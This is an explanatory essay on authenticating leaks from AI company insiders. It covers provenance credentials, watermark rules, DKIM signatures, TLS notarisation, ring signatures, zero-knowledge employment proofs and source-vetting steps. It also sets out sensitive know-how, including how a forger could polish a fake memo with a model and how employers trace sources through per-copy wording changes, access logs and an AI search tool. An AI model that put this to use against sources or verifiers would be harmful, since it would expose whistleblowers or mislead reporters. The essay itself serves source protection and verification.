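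C2PA partly protects sources by allowing redaction. When someone makes a new version of a signed file, the software can delete an assertion from the older manifest, such as a location, and record that it did so. The old signature still verifies because it covers a list of the assertions' hashes instead of the assertions themselves. But the standard doesn't allow anyone to redact the list of edits or the hash that ties the manifest to the file, and the old certificate stays in place. A source would be safer removing the whole record, but would then lose its value as evidence.

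Human-rights groups worry about people who cannot safely or practically provide such records. WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, has warned of a digital divide between content with provenance and content without it. Young and colleagues cite that warning and expect the public to become more sceptical of material without credentials as credentials become common. Their example is a citizen who films an atrocity without the right tools. An insider who removes a file's credentials for safety would face the same suspicion. C2PA has a task force on threats and human rights, but a technical standard can't stop viewers from treating a missing record as a sign of forgery.

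### What the marking rules offer a checker

Much of the recent spread of watermarks is a response to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The EU amended the timetable in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Systems that reached the market from 2 August onwards had to comply immediately, while older ones had a grace period, now over, until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

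A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out how companies can comply. Garina reports that it prescribes no single technique, because none is yet effective, reliable, robust and interoperable all at once. Companies are supposed to combine methods and give people a way to detect the marks. Around 190 organisations signed the code, according to Anthropic. Access to detectors is the most useful part for newsrooms. Anthropic already admits news organisations and fact-checkers to its private preview because of its commitments under the code.

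The rules leave large gaps for anyone examining a leak. The law firm Cobalt notes that companies need not mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August. Short text may also go unmarked. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said watermarking affects quality only in very short texts and the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens. Most workplace chat messages are shorter than that. In many cases, the Act also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to label them, but a forger is unlikely to comply.

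Checkers also have to try each company's detector, according to the news technology body IPTC. If four detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human writing, a human-written memo has about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm. The code sets 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection interoperable, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. Interoperability could reduce the work of checking, and perhaps the number of companies that receive a copy of the leak.

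California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not help with a forged memo unless the leak were a picture of one. As the law stood in January 2026, when legislators were still amending it, Young and colleagues described duties that begin in stages:

| Start date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden mark in AI-made content and offer the public a free detection tool |
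| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Keep provenance data where feasible and let users inspect it |
| January 2027 | Platforms that host AI models | Stop knowingly offering systems that leave out the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

The hidden mark must include the provider's name, the system's version and the date of creation. Those details could expose a forgery more decisively than a detector's score. For example, a source might send a photograph of a staff badge, supposedly taken in 2024, with a mark that lists an image model released in 2026. The image cannot be what the source says it is, although it may be an edited version of a real photograph.

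The duty on hosting platforms could extend marking to some downloadable models, closing one of the easier routes for a forger. But Young and colleagues doubt that any mark can meet the law's standard of "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". They also warn that the wording on provenance data may lead platforms to display ordinary photo metadata, such as the editable date stored in a camera file. Viewers might trust that date more because a platform displayed it.

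## Signed material

A reporter who cannot rely on a detector or a watermark may ask a source for digitally signed material. A digital signature is a value that the signer calculates from a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Better image and text generators don't help a forger produce a signature, because the forger would still need the secret key.

A request for signed material is ambiguous because several people or computers could hold the key. A source who signs every message with a new key shows only that the same person wrote them all, and a hoaxer can do that in seconds. A checker can learn more from other signatures. A company's mail server may already have signed an email, and a notary can sign a record of what a website sent. An employee can sign on behalf of a group without revealing which member they are, or use a login signed by Google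 to prove that they have a work account. Content credentials are also signatures, but internal documents seldom have them.

### Email that the company's server signed

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) requires the least effort from a source, because the signature often exists before anyone thinks of leaking the message. Mail providers adopted DKIM to stop spammers from faking senders' addresses. When an email leaves a company, the mail server signs the content and most of the headers, the lines that give details such as the sender, recipient and date. It signs with a secret key that belongs to the company's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. The server adds the signature to the message, along with a label for the key, called a selector.

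The receiving server uses the selector to look up the public key in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. According to *The DKIM Public Key Archive*, Gmail's selector is usually something like 20230601, after the date when Google last changed the key. If the signature matches, a server with the domain's key sent the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts since.

Anyone with the original file and the public key can repeat a signature check years later. In 2020, people who had a laptop that supposedly belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, gave the security researcher Rob Graham one email from 2015. Google had retired the key by then, but other people had archived it, so Graham could still verify the signature. This authenticated only that email, not the rest of the laptop's contents. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes the case in Cryptography Engineering's *Ok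 Google*, along with earlier ones involving WikiLeaks, ProPublica and the Associated Press.

A larger case concerned thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Bloomberg News (2025) reported that it had strongly authenticated some of them and found no meaningful evidence of fakery. Four outside experts reviewed its methods. The reporters also found evidence that someone had deleted some emails. DKIM protects each message separately, so it cannot show that a message is missing, such as a reply correcting an alarming claim. According to *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025), the reporters therefore also used metadata, public information and interviews with people involved.

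DKIM would expose the kind of tampering that Citizen Lab found in David Satter's stolen files. If a thief changed a number in a signed email from an AI company, the signature would no longer match, and a reporter could detect the change without the company's copy.

Much of what an insider might leak has no such signature. Servers sign mail mainly for delivery to other domains, so a message between two colleagues may never get one. Chat messages and shared documents don't get one either. If an employee forwards an internal email to a private account, the company's server will usually sign the forwarded copy. But that signature covers whatever text the employee sent, including any changes to the original email, so it proves that the employee's account sent the text but not that the original author wrote it.

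The strength of the key matters too. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that Google and several other companies used keys so short that an attacker could crack them within hours on rented computers. He used cracked keys to forge emails from Google's founders. Google then switched to longer keys, so a valid signature from before the change is weaker evidence than a recent one.

A DKIM signature convinces anyone who can check it, but the source may have to reveal a lot. The signed headers usually include the recipient's address, and removing it invalidates the signature. If an executive emailed one outside contractor, the file that proves the email is genuine also identifies the contractor. A reporter can check the file privately and publish only the text, but readers then have to trust the reporter's result.

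### Publishing old keys so that people can deny stolen mail

Green considers this lasting proof a mistake. DKIM only has to work for the hours or days a message takes to arrive, and customers never asked for permanent proof that their mail is authentic. That proof makes stolen mail more valuable to blackmailers, because a thief can show that it is real. In 2020 Green asked Google to replace its keys regularly and publish each old secret key. Anyone could then forge a signed email from the period when an old key was in use, so a valid signature from that key would no longer prove that an email was real.

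Some administrators already do this for their own domains. The owner of rya.nc runs a daily script to change the key, and diziet (2023) released a tool, described in *DKIM*, that other administrators can use. In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green designed signatures that become forgeable after a while, which would build the same protection into the cryptography.

Publishing a signing key does not weaken the evidence for a message if someone can show that the signed message existed before the key was published. Suppose a company retires a key on 1 March and publishes it on 8 March. A reporter who receives a signed email on 5 March can calculate the file's hash and lodge the hash with a public timestamping service before 8 March, and can later show that the email existed before outsiders could have forged it. Timestamping would not help a reporter who first receives the email on 9 March.

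Green knew about this objection and thought it mattered little, because the main danger was a thief who breaks into an account and finds years of old mail. The proposal would therefore do the most harm to insiders who leak older emails. An insider could still prove that last week's email is genuine, but could not do the same for a two-year-old warning that executives ignored, and the company could call that warning a forgery with less risk of being contradicted. Green would accept that loss to protect everyone else's email.

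### Why a recorded web session proves nothing by itself

Employees read much of their company's unsigned material, including chat, in a web browser. The browser's connection uses TLS, the encryption behind "https". *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains why a source's recording of the encrypted session would not serve as proof.

At the start of a session, the website proves its identity with a public-key signature. The browser and the website then agree on shared secret keys, which they use to encrypt each message and show that nobody has altered it. Because both hold the same keys, each can tell that a message came from the other, but a third person cannot tell which of them created it. A source who has the session's keys can therefore invent a reply from the website that passes the same checks as a real one.

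DECO and a similar system, TLSNotary, solve this by never giving the source the whole key. A second party, the verifier, joins the source's side of the connection. TLSNotary's *Key Exchange* describes how the website calculates the session's secret as usual, while the source and the verifier each get only a share of it, and the two shares add up to the secret. In an example with small numbers, where sums keep only their last two digits, the source's share might be 65 and the verifier's 77. These add up to 142, so the secret is 42. The source learns nothing about the secret from 65 alone, because depending on the verifier's share, the secret could be any number from 0 to 99.

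The source and the verifier keep their shares separate during the session by using multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Together they encrypt the request and process the reply, but the verifier sees none of the text. The source's computer then commits to the reply by sending a value that fixes the content without revealing it. The source can later disclose chosen parts, which the verifier checks against that commitment and the website's certificate.

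A newsroom can act as the verifier itself or rely on a notary, a separate service that signs the result for others to check. Either way, somebody has to be trustworthy. A source who colludes with a notary can fake a session, so TLSNotary's *Introduction* suggests asking for signatures from several notaries. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) warns that such proofs convince only people who trust the verifier that took part, contrary to a common belief. Readers would have to rely on that verifier much as they rely on a reporter who has met an anonymous source.

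### What a notarised chat page could show

A notarised session could show that a chat service's server sent certain words, labelled with a particular sender and workspace, to a logged-in account at a certain time. That would stop a forger who rewrites a page in the browser before taking a screenshot, but not one who sets up a free workspace with accounts in executives' names, because the real server would deliver those messages too. The source must therefore also disclose the workspace's identifier, and the reporter must confirm independently that it belongs to the company.

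Selective disclosure also lets a source mislead by leaving out context. A source could reveal the words "safe to release" from a message that began "Nobody here thinks it is". Zhang and colleagues call protection against this "context integrity". They use the labels that mark where each item in web data begins and ends to prove that the disclosed words appear in the expected place. For a chat page, a reporter could insist on seeing whole messages with their senders and times, but the source could still hide the next message, in which somebody points out a mistake.

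According to TLSNotary, the notary can see the time of the session, the size of the messages and some technical settings, but not the content or which website the source visited. The connection looks ordinary to the website.

The employer might notice anyway. TLSNotary estimated that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, the source's computer would upload about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte it sent to the website and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte it received. A 5-kilobyte request for a 2-megabyte chat page would therefore require uploading about 155 megabytes (25 + 50 + 80). On a monitored work laptop, that would be an odd amount to upload while reading one page. The browser extension also connects through a relay, so if the relay runs on someone else's computer, the company's chat service may record a login from an unfamiliar address.

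A newer proxy mode uses much less data but places the verifier between the source and the website. It also relies on the source being unable to tamper with that part of the network. The login would appear to come from the verifier's address, which could expose the source if the employer checks its records.

### Ring signatures

Notarised sessions and signed emails authenticate material, but a source with only testimony to offer might want to prove that they belong to a group. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) gives the example of Bob, a cabinet minister who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would identify Bob, while an anonymous message would give the journalist no reason to believe that a minister had sent it. Group signatures, an older method, require a manager who can identify the signer, and the prime minister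 might control the manager.

A ring signature shows that someone on a list signed a message without revealing which person it was. The signer needs only their own secret key and the public keys of the others on the list, who don't have to agree or even know about it.

Each member's public key defines a rule, g, that turns one number into another. Anyone can apply the rule, but only the owner of the secret key can undo it. A signature contains a number x for each member and a starting number v. The rules turn x₁, x₂ and so on into y₁ = g₁(x₁), y₂ = g₂(x₂) and so on. For a ring of r people, the signature is valid if these values satisfy the ring equation:

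Eₖ(yᵣ ⊕ Eₖ(yᵣ₋₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Eₖ(y₁ ⊕ v) … )) = v

The symbol ⊕ means combining two numbers bit by bit. Eₖ is a reversible scrambling step. Its key k is a hash of the message, so changing the message breaks the equation. The calculation starts with v, takes in each member's value in turn, and must end at v again, which closes the ring.

To sign, a member picks v and everyone else's x at random. The signer then calculates forwards from v at the start of the ring and backwards from v at the end, stopping at their own place. Exactly one value of y fits the gap, and the signer uses their secret key to find the x that produces it. An outsider can calculate this y too, but cannot find the x.

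A toy version for three employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, uses single digits. It replaces ⊕ with addition and keeps only the last digit of every result. Ana's rule is to cube a number, Ben's is to multiply it by 3, and Chloe's is to multiply it by 7. Anyone could undo these simple rules, so the example assumes that only each rule's owner can, as with real ones. The scrambling step is to multiply by 3 and add k, where k is derived from the message and equals 4 here.

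Suppose that Ben is the signer. He picks v = 5, gives Ana the number 2 and gives Chloe the number 6. Calculating forwards, Ana's 2 becomes 8, 5 + 8 leaves 3, and scrambling 3 gives 3. Calculating backwards from the final 5, the number before the last scrambling must have been 7. Chloe's 6 becomes 2, so the value leaving Ben's place must be 5. Only y = 4 turns the incoming 3 into an outgoing 5, and Ben undoes his rule to get x = 8. The signature consists of v = 5 and the numbers 2, 8 and 6, and anyone can check it:

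| Member | Number in the signature | After the member's rule | Added to the incoming value | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 5 + 8 → 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 3 + 4 → 7 | 5 |
| Chloe | 6 | 2 | 5 + 2 → 7 | 5, which equals v |

Ana could have made the same signature. If she had picked v = 5, given Ben 8 and given Chloe 6, only 8 would have fitted her gap, and undoing her rule would have given 2. Chloe would likewise have arrived at 6. For v = 5 there are 10 × 10 = 100 valid sets of numbers, because the signer can choose two digits freely and the third follows. Each set is equally likely whoever signs, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could not tell from the numbers who closed the ring. Without other evidence, an observer has only a 1/r chance of naming the signer in a ring of r members.

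A ring signature has a different use when the ring contains only the source and the reporter. The reporter knows that the source signed, because the reporter did not. Nobody else can tell which of them signed, since the reporter could have made the signature alone. The source has to give the reporter a name, but if the reporter's files leak, the signature does not prove that the source wrote the message.

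Rivest and colleagues also described how a signer could claim authorship later, such as after the prime minister has lost power. The signer generates the other members' numbers from a secret seed instead of picking them at random, and reveals the seed when it is safe. But this weakens the guarantee of anonymity, because an attacker with enough computing power could search for the seed. An employer who finds the seed on the source's computer could also prove who signed.

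Ring signatures have a serious practical problem, because a journalist has to know that the public keys belong to real employees. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* suggests using keys from Nostr, a social network whose users control their own keys, but its author does not expect many Anthropic or OpenAI employees to join. Basic ring signatures also don't show whether two messages came from different people, so one employee could fake corroboration by signing five letters that seem to come from five colleagues. Linkable ring signatures prevent this by revealing when the same key has signed twice.

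### Proving a work account without giving a name

Most employees don't publish signing keys, but they have work accounts. A zero-knowledge proof can use such an account to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. StealthNote, an anonymous message board, does this with "Sign in with Google". Lisa A. (2025) explains the steps in *StealthNote*.

When someone signs in with a work account, Google returns a signed token containing their name, email address and company domain. StealthNote has Google include a hash of the user's message in the token, which ties the login to that message. Publishing the token would identify the author, so the browser instead calculates a proof that it holds a token with Google's valid signature, this message hash and an address at the company. The name, full address and signature stay on the user's device. StealthNote's server checks the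 proof, and readers can check it again in their own browsers.

Users of the workplace forum Blind give it their work email address. StealthNote was built to avoid this, as was an earlier message board described in *Nozee*. A break-in at StealthNote should therefore expose fewer names, but companies that manage their employees' Google accounts can often see which outside services those employees have signed in to. If only one employee signed in to StealthNote on the day a post appeared, the employer can work out who wrote it despite the proof.

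ZK Email applies the same idea to DKIM. It could prove that a company's server signed an email containing a certain sentence without revealing the recipient's address, which anyone checking the raw email would see. The user needs the original email file, whereas a login proof takes only a few clicks, so a developer described in Stellar (2026) preferred login proofs.

An email with a valid company signature does not by itself prove that the source works there, since anyone who has heard from the company's recruiter has one. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a remedy that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built with Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers. The tool generates a random grocery list, which the source sends from their work address to a private one. An outsider would not have an email from the company containing that list, so the signature shows that the source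 can use a company account.

The employer sees what looks like an ordinary reminder email. But the tool's code is public, so a suspicious company could search its outgoing mail for similar lists. The source also uploads the email for the server to check, so this server, unlike StealthNote's, receives a file that normally contains the source's work address.

The same team built a browser extension that avoids the employer's systems. LinkedIn and GitHub let users confirm a work email address, and the extension uses TLSNotary to prove that one of these sites has confirmed the source's address, with the source's name blacked out. Former employees can also use it if they confirmed the address before leaving. Trapp says the process happens entirely on the source's device, but TLSNotary requires a second party, according to its documentation, so a source still has to decide whose notary to use.

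The lab's remaining prototype checks whether a visitor is connecting from a company's network and disguises the connection as traffic to an ordinary website. It then issues a signed token showing that an anonymous user was recently inside that network. A guest in the building might be able to get the same token.

### Which tools people use

DKIM is the only one of these methods with a record of authenticating major leaks. A research group at the Ethereum Foundation is actively developing TLSNotary. According to TLSNotary, the group released a first beta version on 14 November 2026. It works only with TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol, so a company could block it by switching that version off. PSE's *TLSNotary* lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. The project has withdrawn its earlier tools, including PageSigner, because of a security flaw. DECO's design covers TLS 1.3, but it began as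 a research system.

Nostringer, a ring-signature tool for Nostr keys, had not had a formal security audit when *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* described it, and the author advised against using it where the stakes are real. StealthNote's condition is harder to judge, because an old snapshot in Ecosyste.ms' *StealthNote* (2024) records the last code change in November 2024, but people were still using the site in 2025. BitDegree's *StealthNote Uses Zero-Knowledge Proof to Let Employees Go Incognito* describes users from cryptocurrency firms and universities who mostly posted greetings and support for privacy tools.

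There appears to be no public case of an AI company's employee using a notarised session, a ring signature or a zero-knowledge proof to support a leak. Employees have instead had other people verify their identities. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused to allow. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the organisers verified signatures and let signers stay anonymous. About half of the more than 450 signers stayed anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

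In July, AI company employees signed a statement on the pace of AI development. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous. Employees may have felt less need for anonymity because Anthropic's chief executive and several chief scientists had signed. Both lists suggest that many employees will prove their employment if doing so is easy and they trust the people checking. Neither list involved secret information, which would carry a greater risk.

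### What a valid signature leaves open

All these methods show where something came from or which group its author belongs to, but not whether it is true. Meta's estimate of its revenue from scam advertisements would have been just as disputed in a signed email. An employee with a grudge can email a false accusation to a private address and get a valid signature from the company's server. The signature shows that the accusation came from someone with a company account, but the accusation is still only testimony.

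The person using an account may not be its holder. If the operators behind "Bai Bin" had broken into an AI company engineer's mailbox, they could have sent forgeries that passed a DKIM check, and they might also have been able to log in to services in the engineer's name. A dishonest employee could also lease out a work login, as the Taiwanese firm allegedly did with LINE accounts. Checking signatures is therefore a much more reliable defense against a hoaxer with a chatbot than against an intelligence agency.

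Proof that a source has a company address doesn't show that they have seen the safety tests in question, because the address may belong to a recruiter, an intern or a salesperson. To show that the source could have known about an experiment, the proof would have to cover a smaller group, which makes the source easier to find.

Suppose that 1,000 employees could have made a ring signature, but only 12 saw the document that the message describes. An employer with a record of who opened the document can reduce the source's anonymity set to those 12, which raises its chance of picking the source at random from 0.1% to 8.3%. The contents of a message can therefore help identify the source even when the signature doesn't. Rivest and colleagues wrote that their scheme gave the whistleblower "perfect protection" even if a judge forced the journalist to hand over the signed document, but this is true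 only of the signature.

The set may be smaller still if few employees have keys. If 40 of the 1,000 do, including the source, each of the other 11 readers has about a 4% chance of having one. On average, only about 0.43 of those 11 readers would be in the ring (11 × 39 / 999). A signed message would then reveal more about the source's identity than an unsigned one. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* gives an extreme example by publishing a message that either its author or Edward Snowden must have signed. The signature doesn't show which of them did, but every reader would guess correctly.

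The source could instead form a ring of only the 12 readers. The signature would then be better evidence, because it would show that the signer had access to the document. The employer would learn little from it that wasn't already in its own records. But publishing it would name 11 colleagues who never agreed to take part and might face questions or worse.

### Whether reporters should demand a signature

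People who want newsrooms to expect signatures can argue that forgers find little else hard to fake. Software can also check a signature almost at once, while a reporter may need hours to check a forged report. A valid signature makes a false denial much harder, because the company would have to explain how its own server signed a forged email. With a ring signature or a zero-knowledge proof, the reporter may not need to learn the source's name, and so could not reveal it under pressure.

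Many genuine insiders cannot sign anything safely. They may have only a chat message, a monitored laptop or a memory of a meeting, and a contractor may have no company account. The employer also controls much of what employees can prove. It can keep sensitive discussions off email, publish its old DKIM keys, or block logins to outside services. Zhang and colleagues similarly noted that when a system relies on a website's cooperation, the website can decide which data its users may export. If the public treated every unsigned leak as fake, companies could discredit future leaks by making sure that no internal material carried a usable signature.

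The effect of a demand depends on how many genuine sources could meet it. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that one in five supposed insiders is genuine, and that 1% of the false ones can supply a valid proof by using someone else's account:

| Genuine sources who can supply a proof | Chance that a source with a proof is genuine | Chance that a source without one is genuine |
|---|---|---|
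| 5% | 56% | 19% |
| 30% | 88% | 15% |
| 60% | 94% | 9% |
| 90% | 96% | 2% |

For the newer methods, the first row is probably the closest to reality at present. In that case, a missing proof lowers the chance that the source is genuine only from 20% to 19%. If a newsroom still required a proof, out of 1,000 supposed insiders it would listen to 10 genuine ones and 8 impostors, and turn away 190 genuine ones.

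If signing became easy and safe, the last row would apply, and it would be reasonable to doubt anyone who did not sign. This would help verification in general but hurt the remaining 10%, who may well be the people under the closest surveillance. Their evidence would be doubted more even though it had not changed.

A reporter can avoid much of this harm by asking for a signature without requiring one, and by asking only for something that should already exist. If a source says an AI company emailed a warning to an outside contractor last month, the original probably has a DKIM signature. A source who claims to have that email but sends only a screenshot should be able to explain why. One good reason would be that the headers show the recipient's address, in which case the reporter could offer to check the file without publishing it. A source who describes a conversation in a meeting has nothing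 comparable to provide, so the lack of a signature should not count against them.

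## Checking a source without exposing them

Few insiders can offer signed material, so a reporter or lawyer usually has to check them by asking questions and finding other people who know the facts. Because these checks can expose a genuine source, a careful checker starts with steps that involve only the source and brings in colleagues, experts and the company after most impostors have dropped out.

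### From first contact to the request for comment

First contact should leave no trace at work. Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, warns visitors that their employer may already have logged their visit if they are using a work computer, phone or network. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which runs an advice service for AI company insiders described in its *Third Opinion*, recommends using a personal computer, a public network that the person rarely uses, and Tor, which hides where a connection comes from. Sources should also get the reporter's address from the publication's own website, because impostors pose as reporters too. A reporter who refuses to log in anywhere to see a file avoids traps like the one "Bai Bin" set. But a safe channel doesn't verify who is writing, since hoaxers can install Signal too.

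Next, the source shows proof of employment to one person, who tells everyone else only that the check succeeded. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab recommends revealing only the personal information needed to verify the job. A photograph of a badge is now too easy to forge, so the checker could meet the source, look at the badge and watch them open a work app on their phone. That would stop most hoaxers who work remotely, though a forged badge and an imitation app, or a borrowed phone, might pass. Emailing a code to the source's work address is dangerous because, as Trapp points out, the employer can read that mailbox. Cryptographic proofs avoid some of these problems, but few sources are likely to have one ready.

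A meeting reveals the source's face and usually their name. Trapp notes that a court could force a journalist to give up a source, so it may be better to show the proof to a lawyer whose conversations are legally privileged. Whoever sees it should avoid keeping a copy.

Editors outside the AI industry have been considering similar checks since impostors began selling articles under real journalists' names. Looi (2026), in *The age of impersonators and AI*, reports hearing that the journal Science now insists on a video call with every journalist. Other editors ask callers to touch their face and show the back of their monitor. Looi's own team planned to contact writers through a channel other than email. That would also catch someone using a real engineer's name, because the real engineer would be confused by the message. Mentioning a leak in the message could expose a genuine source, because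 notifications from a site such as LinkedIn may go to a work mailbox.

The checker can then ask about private details that an outsider could not research, such as how staff reserve time on the company's computers or what an internal tool displays when a job fails. These questions can expose an impostor who has a convincing badge. A former employee can suggest them without being told about the leak. Suppose that real employees answer 85% of such questions correctly, because people forget things and tools change, while impostors answer 30% correctly. If the checker asks five questions and requires at least four right answers, about 84% of real employees and 3% of impostors pass. Requiring all five would reject more than half of the real employees.

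Those figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of questions. If an impostor's chatbot can find 70% of the answers in press reports, job advertisements and workplace forums, 53% of impostors pass. An intruder who controls an employee's mailbox can do better by having software search it during the conversation. The questions should cover things that hundreds of colleagues know, rather than what happened in a meeting of five, so that the answers don't identify a genuine source.

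The reporter should find a second source without the first source's help. If the first source supplies the name, one person may be posing as both, using a chatbot to write in two different styles. A patient impostor might even create a LinkedIn profile for a fake former employee, for the reporter to find. The second source also needs separate knowledge, because two employees who heard the same rumour provide only one piece of evidence. A real colleague with first-hand knowledge can expose an invented insider, or a real one who has forged a memo or exaggerated.

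Looking for that colleague may be the riskiest step for a genuine source. If, for illustration, each person the reporter approaches has a 10% chance of telling the company, the company has a 27% chance of finding out when the reporter approaches three people and a 57% chance with eight. Asking about a whole project instead of one memo makes it harder for the company to connect the questions to a particular source.

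A former employee can then review the technical content, as the ridesharing engineer did for Newton. This catches formulas that make no sense and plans that nobody at the company would have written down. A forger can prepare by asking a strong model to criticise the document as a hostile expert would, then fixing the problems it finds. The reviewer may recognise the source from the writing or the subject, and may still have friends at the company, so the reporter should share only the passages that need checking.

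AIWI offers to find experts for journalists and lawyers, and its terms forbid the experts to share the questions they receive. The experts must have no meaningful involvement with an organisation related to the source's employer. They could judge whether an experiment in a leaked report makes sense, but they might not know whether the report is written the way the company writes its reports.

The reporter asks the company for comment last, because asking alerts it to the leak. The company may point to an error that proves a forgery, or confirm the document by its actions, as Meta did when it deleted passages from its chatbot rules. An impostor is therefore safest choosing a subject on which the company never comments. The reporter can ask about the alleged event without mentioning the memo, and can leave out one detail to see whether the company supplies it. If a memo gives a model's failure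 rate as 30%, asking "What failure rate did the tests find?" is safer than quoting the sentence, and it is a better test because an answer of 30% would corroborate the memo. In fairness, the company still needs enough detail to answer a serious accusation.

### How employers trace a leak

Companies can usually record who opened, downloaded or printed a file. The resulting list of suspects includes people who had ordinary reasons to read it. These logs don't show who photographed the screen or heard about the file's contents from a colleague.

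A company can also give each employee a slightly different copy. If a memo has ten places where the wording can vary between two options, such as "about" and "roughly", there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough to give each of 1,000 employees a different one. An article that quotes a passage containing three of those places narrows the search to about 125 people. Quoting six narrows it to about 16, and quoting all ten identifies one person. A language model can now write a thousand versions of a memo in which whole sentences differ, so the changes need not look suspicious.

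A second source also helps. Two randomly chosen versions will differ in about five of the ten places, and a reporter who compares them can avoid quoting those passages. But quoting all five places where they agree would still narrow the search to about 31 people, including both sources.

Text comparison can identify a source even when everyone received the same copy. An investigator can search internal messages for the facts and phrases in an article, or look for employees who write in the same style. AIWI advises people to disguise their style with an open-source language model on their own computer, so they don't send the draft to an AI company.

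OpenAI has reportedly automated much of this search. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites a 2026 report by The Information, security staff give the text of a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The headline of the original report, Palazzolo's *Source*, describes the tool as cross-referencing articles with access logs. The difference between having access and appearing in the logs matters because hundreds of people may have permission to open a file that only a dozen opened.

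The report relies on one person familiar with the matter, so it is itself an anonymous leak with little public corroboration. The claim is plausible because the tool would need only ordinary search and broad permissions. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. If the tool works as described, security staff could also run a reporter's request for comment through it, days before an article appears.

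### Sending the file or describing it

The original file gives a checker the most to test and an employer the most to trace. An email file may carry a signature from the company's server, and a document may record its author and editing history. The same file may contain the source's account name, the time of the download or a mark unique to that copy. Each step away from the original removes some of that risk and some of the evidence:

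| What the source provides | What a checker can still test | What could still identify the source |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Signatures, editing history, layout, wording and facts | Account details, hidden marks, altered wording and access logs |
| A photograph of the screen | Layout, wording and facts | Visible marks, reflections, altered wording and access logs |
| A retyped copy | Wording and facts | Altered wording or figures, and access logs |
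| A description | Facts | Altered figures, and facts that few people knew |

Retyping a document removes hidden data but keeps the exact wording, so a quotation can still expose the source if the company worded each person's copy differently. A description in the source's own words avoids this risk, unless the company also varied the figures. But anyone can type a false memo or describe an imaginary one, so with either method the checker depends almost entirely on what other people confirm.

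A source can avoid part of this choice by showing the original to one trusted person without sending it. That person can read the document on the source's own device, ask to see neighbouring pages and pass on only a description. A forger can still prepare a false file for the meeting, and there is still a log of who opened the real document. A source who goes to a regulator may not need to copy anything. If the source can say which record to request and which team keeps it, an official with sufficient grounds can demand it from the company.

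### What support organisations and officials publish

Organisations that support AI insiders have published more about protecting sources than about testing them. AIWI's Third Opinion largely avoids the need for a test. An insider submits a question that contains nothing confidential and doesn't identify a company, and AIWI finds independent experts to answer it. AIWI asks insiders only to confirm that they honestly want help and to say what type of organisation they work for. It tells callers to keep their cameras off and not to give their real names, and it deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity.

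This works because an expert can say how worrying it would be for a company to ignore its safety testers without knowing whether any company has. An impostor could still waste the expert's time, or use the answers to make a forgery more convincing. AIWI's *Contact Hub* tells people using its separate referral service to leave out the details of their concern, because the conversation is not legally privileged and could come out later in court.

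The same page profiles The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers with legal representation, safe housing, money and help working with the media. It had about 40 cases in the year before AIWI wrote the profile, a third of them in tech. The profile doesn't cover how the network decides which whistleblowers to believe.

Psst publishes more of its procedure. Depositors describe their concern in an encrypted "safe" and can tag it with their organisation, department and type of concern. They can ask for legal advice immediately, store the text privately, or wait until somebody else reports something similar. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand, decrypt the reports to confirm a match, and then contact each depositor without revealing the other's identity. This can produce a second source without a reporter approaching anyone at the company.

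The instructions for depositors do not mention proof of employment. The Harvard lab has built working prototypes for that purpose, but that doesn't mean Psst uses them for real cases. Trapp writes that, according to Psst's fieldwork, outsiders seldom pose as insiders at large technology companies, government agencies and universities, and that lawyers or journalists would filter out false reports later. Trapp gives no numbers, and the judgement may not hold if chatbots make false reports much more common.

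Matching can also be abused. One hoaxer could deposit two similar reports and seem to corroborate their own story. A manager could deposit a false complaint about their own company and learn from a lawyer's call that somebody else had complained. A lawyer who reads both reports might notice that one is vague. The lab's automatic version would compare only the company and the type of issue, such as "AI safety", before releasing the reports to the lawyers. It would require proof of employment, which would stop a hoaxer from outside the company but not the manager.

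Other developers are working on how leaks are delivered. MyPrivacyPolls Gray, a Harvard tool still in development, would send leaks to a registered journalist's inbox without a login or any stored data, according to GIJN, an international network for investigative journalists. An employer or court would have less to find, but the tool wouldn't help the journalist decide whether the sender is genuine.

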